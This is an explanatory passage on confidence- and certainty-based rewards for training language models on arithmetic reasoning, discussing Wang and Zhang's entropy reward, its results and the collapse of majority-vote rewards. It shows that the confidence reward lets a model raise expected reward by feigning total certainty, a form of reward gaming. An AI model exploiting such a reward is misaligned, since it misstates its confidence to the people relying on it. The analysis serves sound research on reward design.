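
Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, add the model's confidence in its calculations to the reward for a right answer. Their software finds every number in a trace that doesn't appear in the problem, computes the token entropy at each one and takes the highest, $H_{\max}$. This gives a confidence of $c = e^{-H_{\max}}$ and an extra reward:

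$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha c & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ -\beta c & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the least certain number has an entropy of 0.4, the confidence is 0.67. The trace gets $0.67\alpha$ for a right answer and $-0.67\beta$ for a wrong one. With an entropy of 1.5, the confidence is only 0.22, so both amounts are much smaller.

The reward is meant to discourage confident errors in individual steps, but its sign depends only on the final answer. A trace with five correct calculations and a mistake at the end gets a penalty on every step, including the correct ones. A misreading can also go undetected, because a model that has already written "a quarter of 24 is" will be almost certain that the next number is 6.

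Unlike the calibration reward in RLCR, this one doesn't favour honest confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average extra reward is:

$$c\,\bigl[\alpha p - \beta(1-p)\bigr]$$

When the bracketed term is positive, higher confidence always increases the expected reward. With $\alpha = \beta$, a model that is right 60% of the time therefore maximizes its expected reward by being completely certain.

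In practice, the reward helped a little. Wang and Zhang trained four models with and without it and tested them on six sets of arithmetic and word problems. The reward raised average accuracy by 0.87 to 2.19 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5 7B, came mostly from one set of questions about tables. On the other five sets, that model's accuracy rose by an average of about 0.75 points.

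On three of the four models, basing the confidence reward on the entropy of the most certain number, or on the average entropy of all the numbers, gave lower accuracy than using no confidence reward. Most calculations have very low entropy, so these versions may mainly reward steps that were already near certain.

Wang and Zhang's full training method also seemed to reduce overconfidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, 15% of wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5, compared with 24% after standard training. For right answers, the share was 32%, compared with 20%. The two methods differed in an earlier stage of fine-tuning too, so the confidence reward may not explain all of the improvement.

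### Certainty as a reward

A reward can also come from the model's certainty alone, without labeled answers. This would let developers train on problems with no known solution. Wang and Zhang cite work by van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) that uses uncertainty as self-feedback. The danger is that a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Suppose a trace earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. In a group of ten traces for the party problem, six reach the wrong answer, 10, through a misreading, and four reach the right answer, 14. With GRPO, the advantage is 0.82 for the wrong answer and −1.22 for the right one, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once every trace gives 10, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the reward can't bring the right answer back, and the model is consistently wrong on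 this problem. If the majority had been right, the same process would have made the right answer more common.

Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell to zero when they rewarded models only for calibrated confidence. That reward at least used answers graded for correctness, whereas a reward for certainty alone uses no graded answers.

Rewarding certainty may also damage reasoning before it reaches such an extreme. A trace's average entropy is easiest to lower at the forks, since most other tokens already have entropy close to zero. Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment suggests that lowering entropy at the forks would make the model less accurate on hard problems, where considering alternatives matters most.
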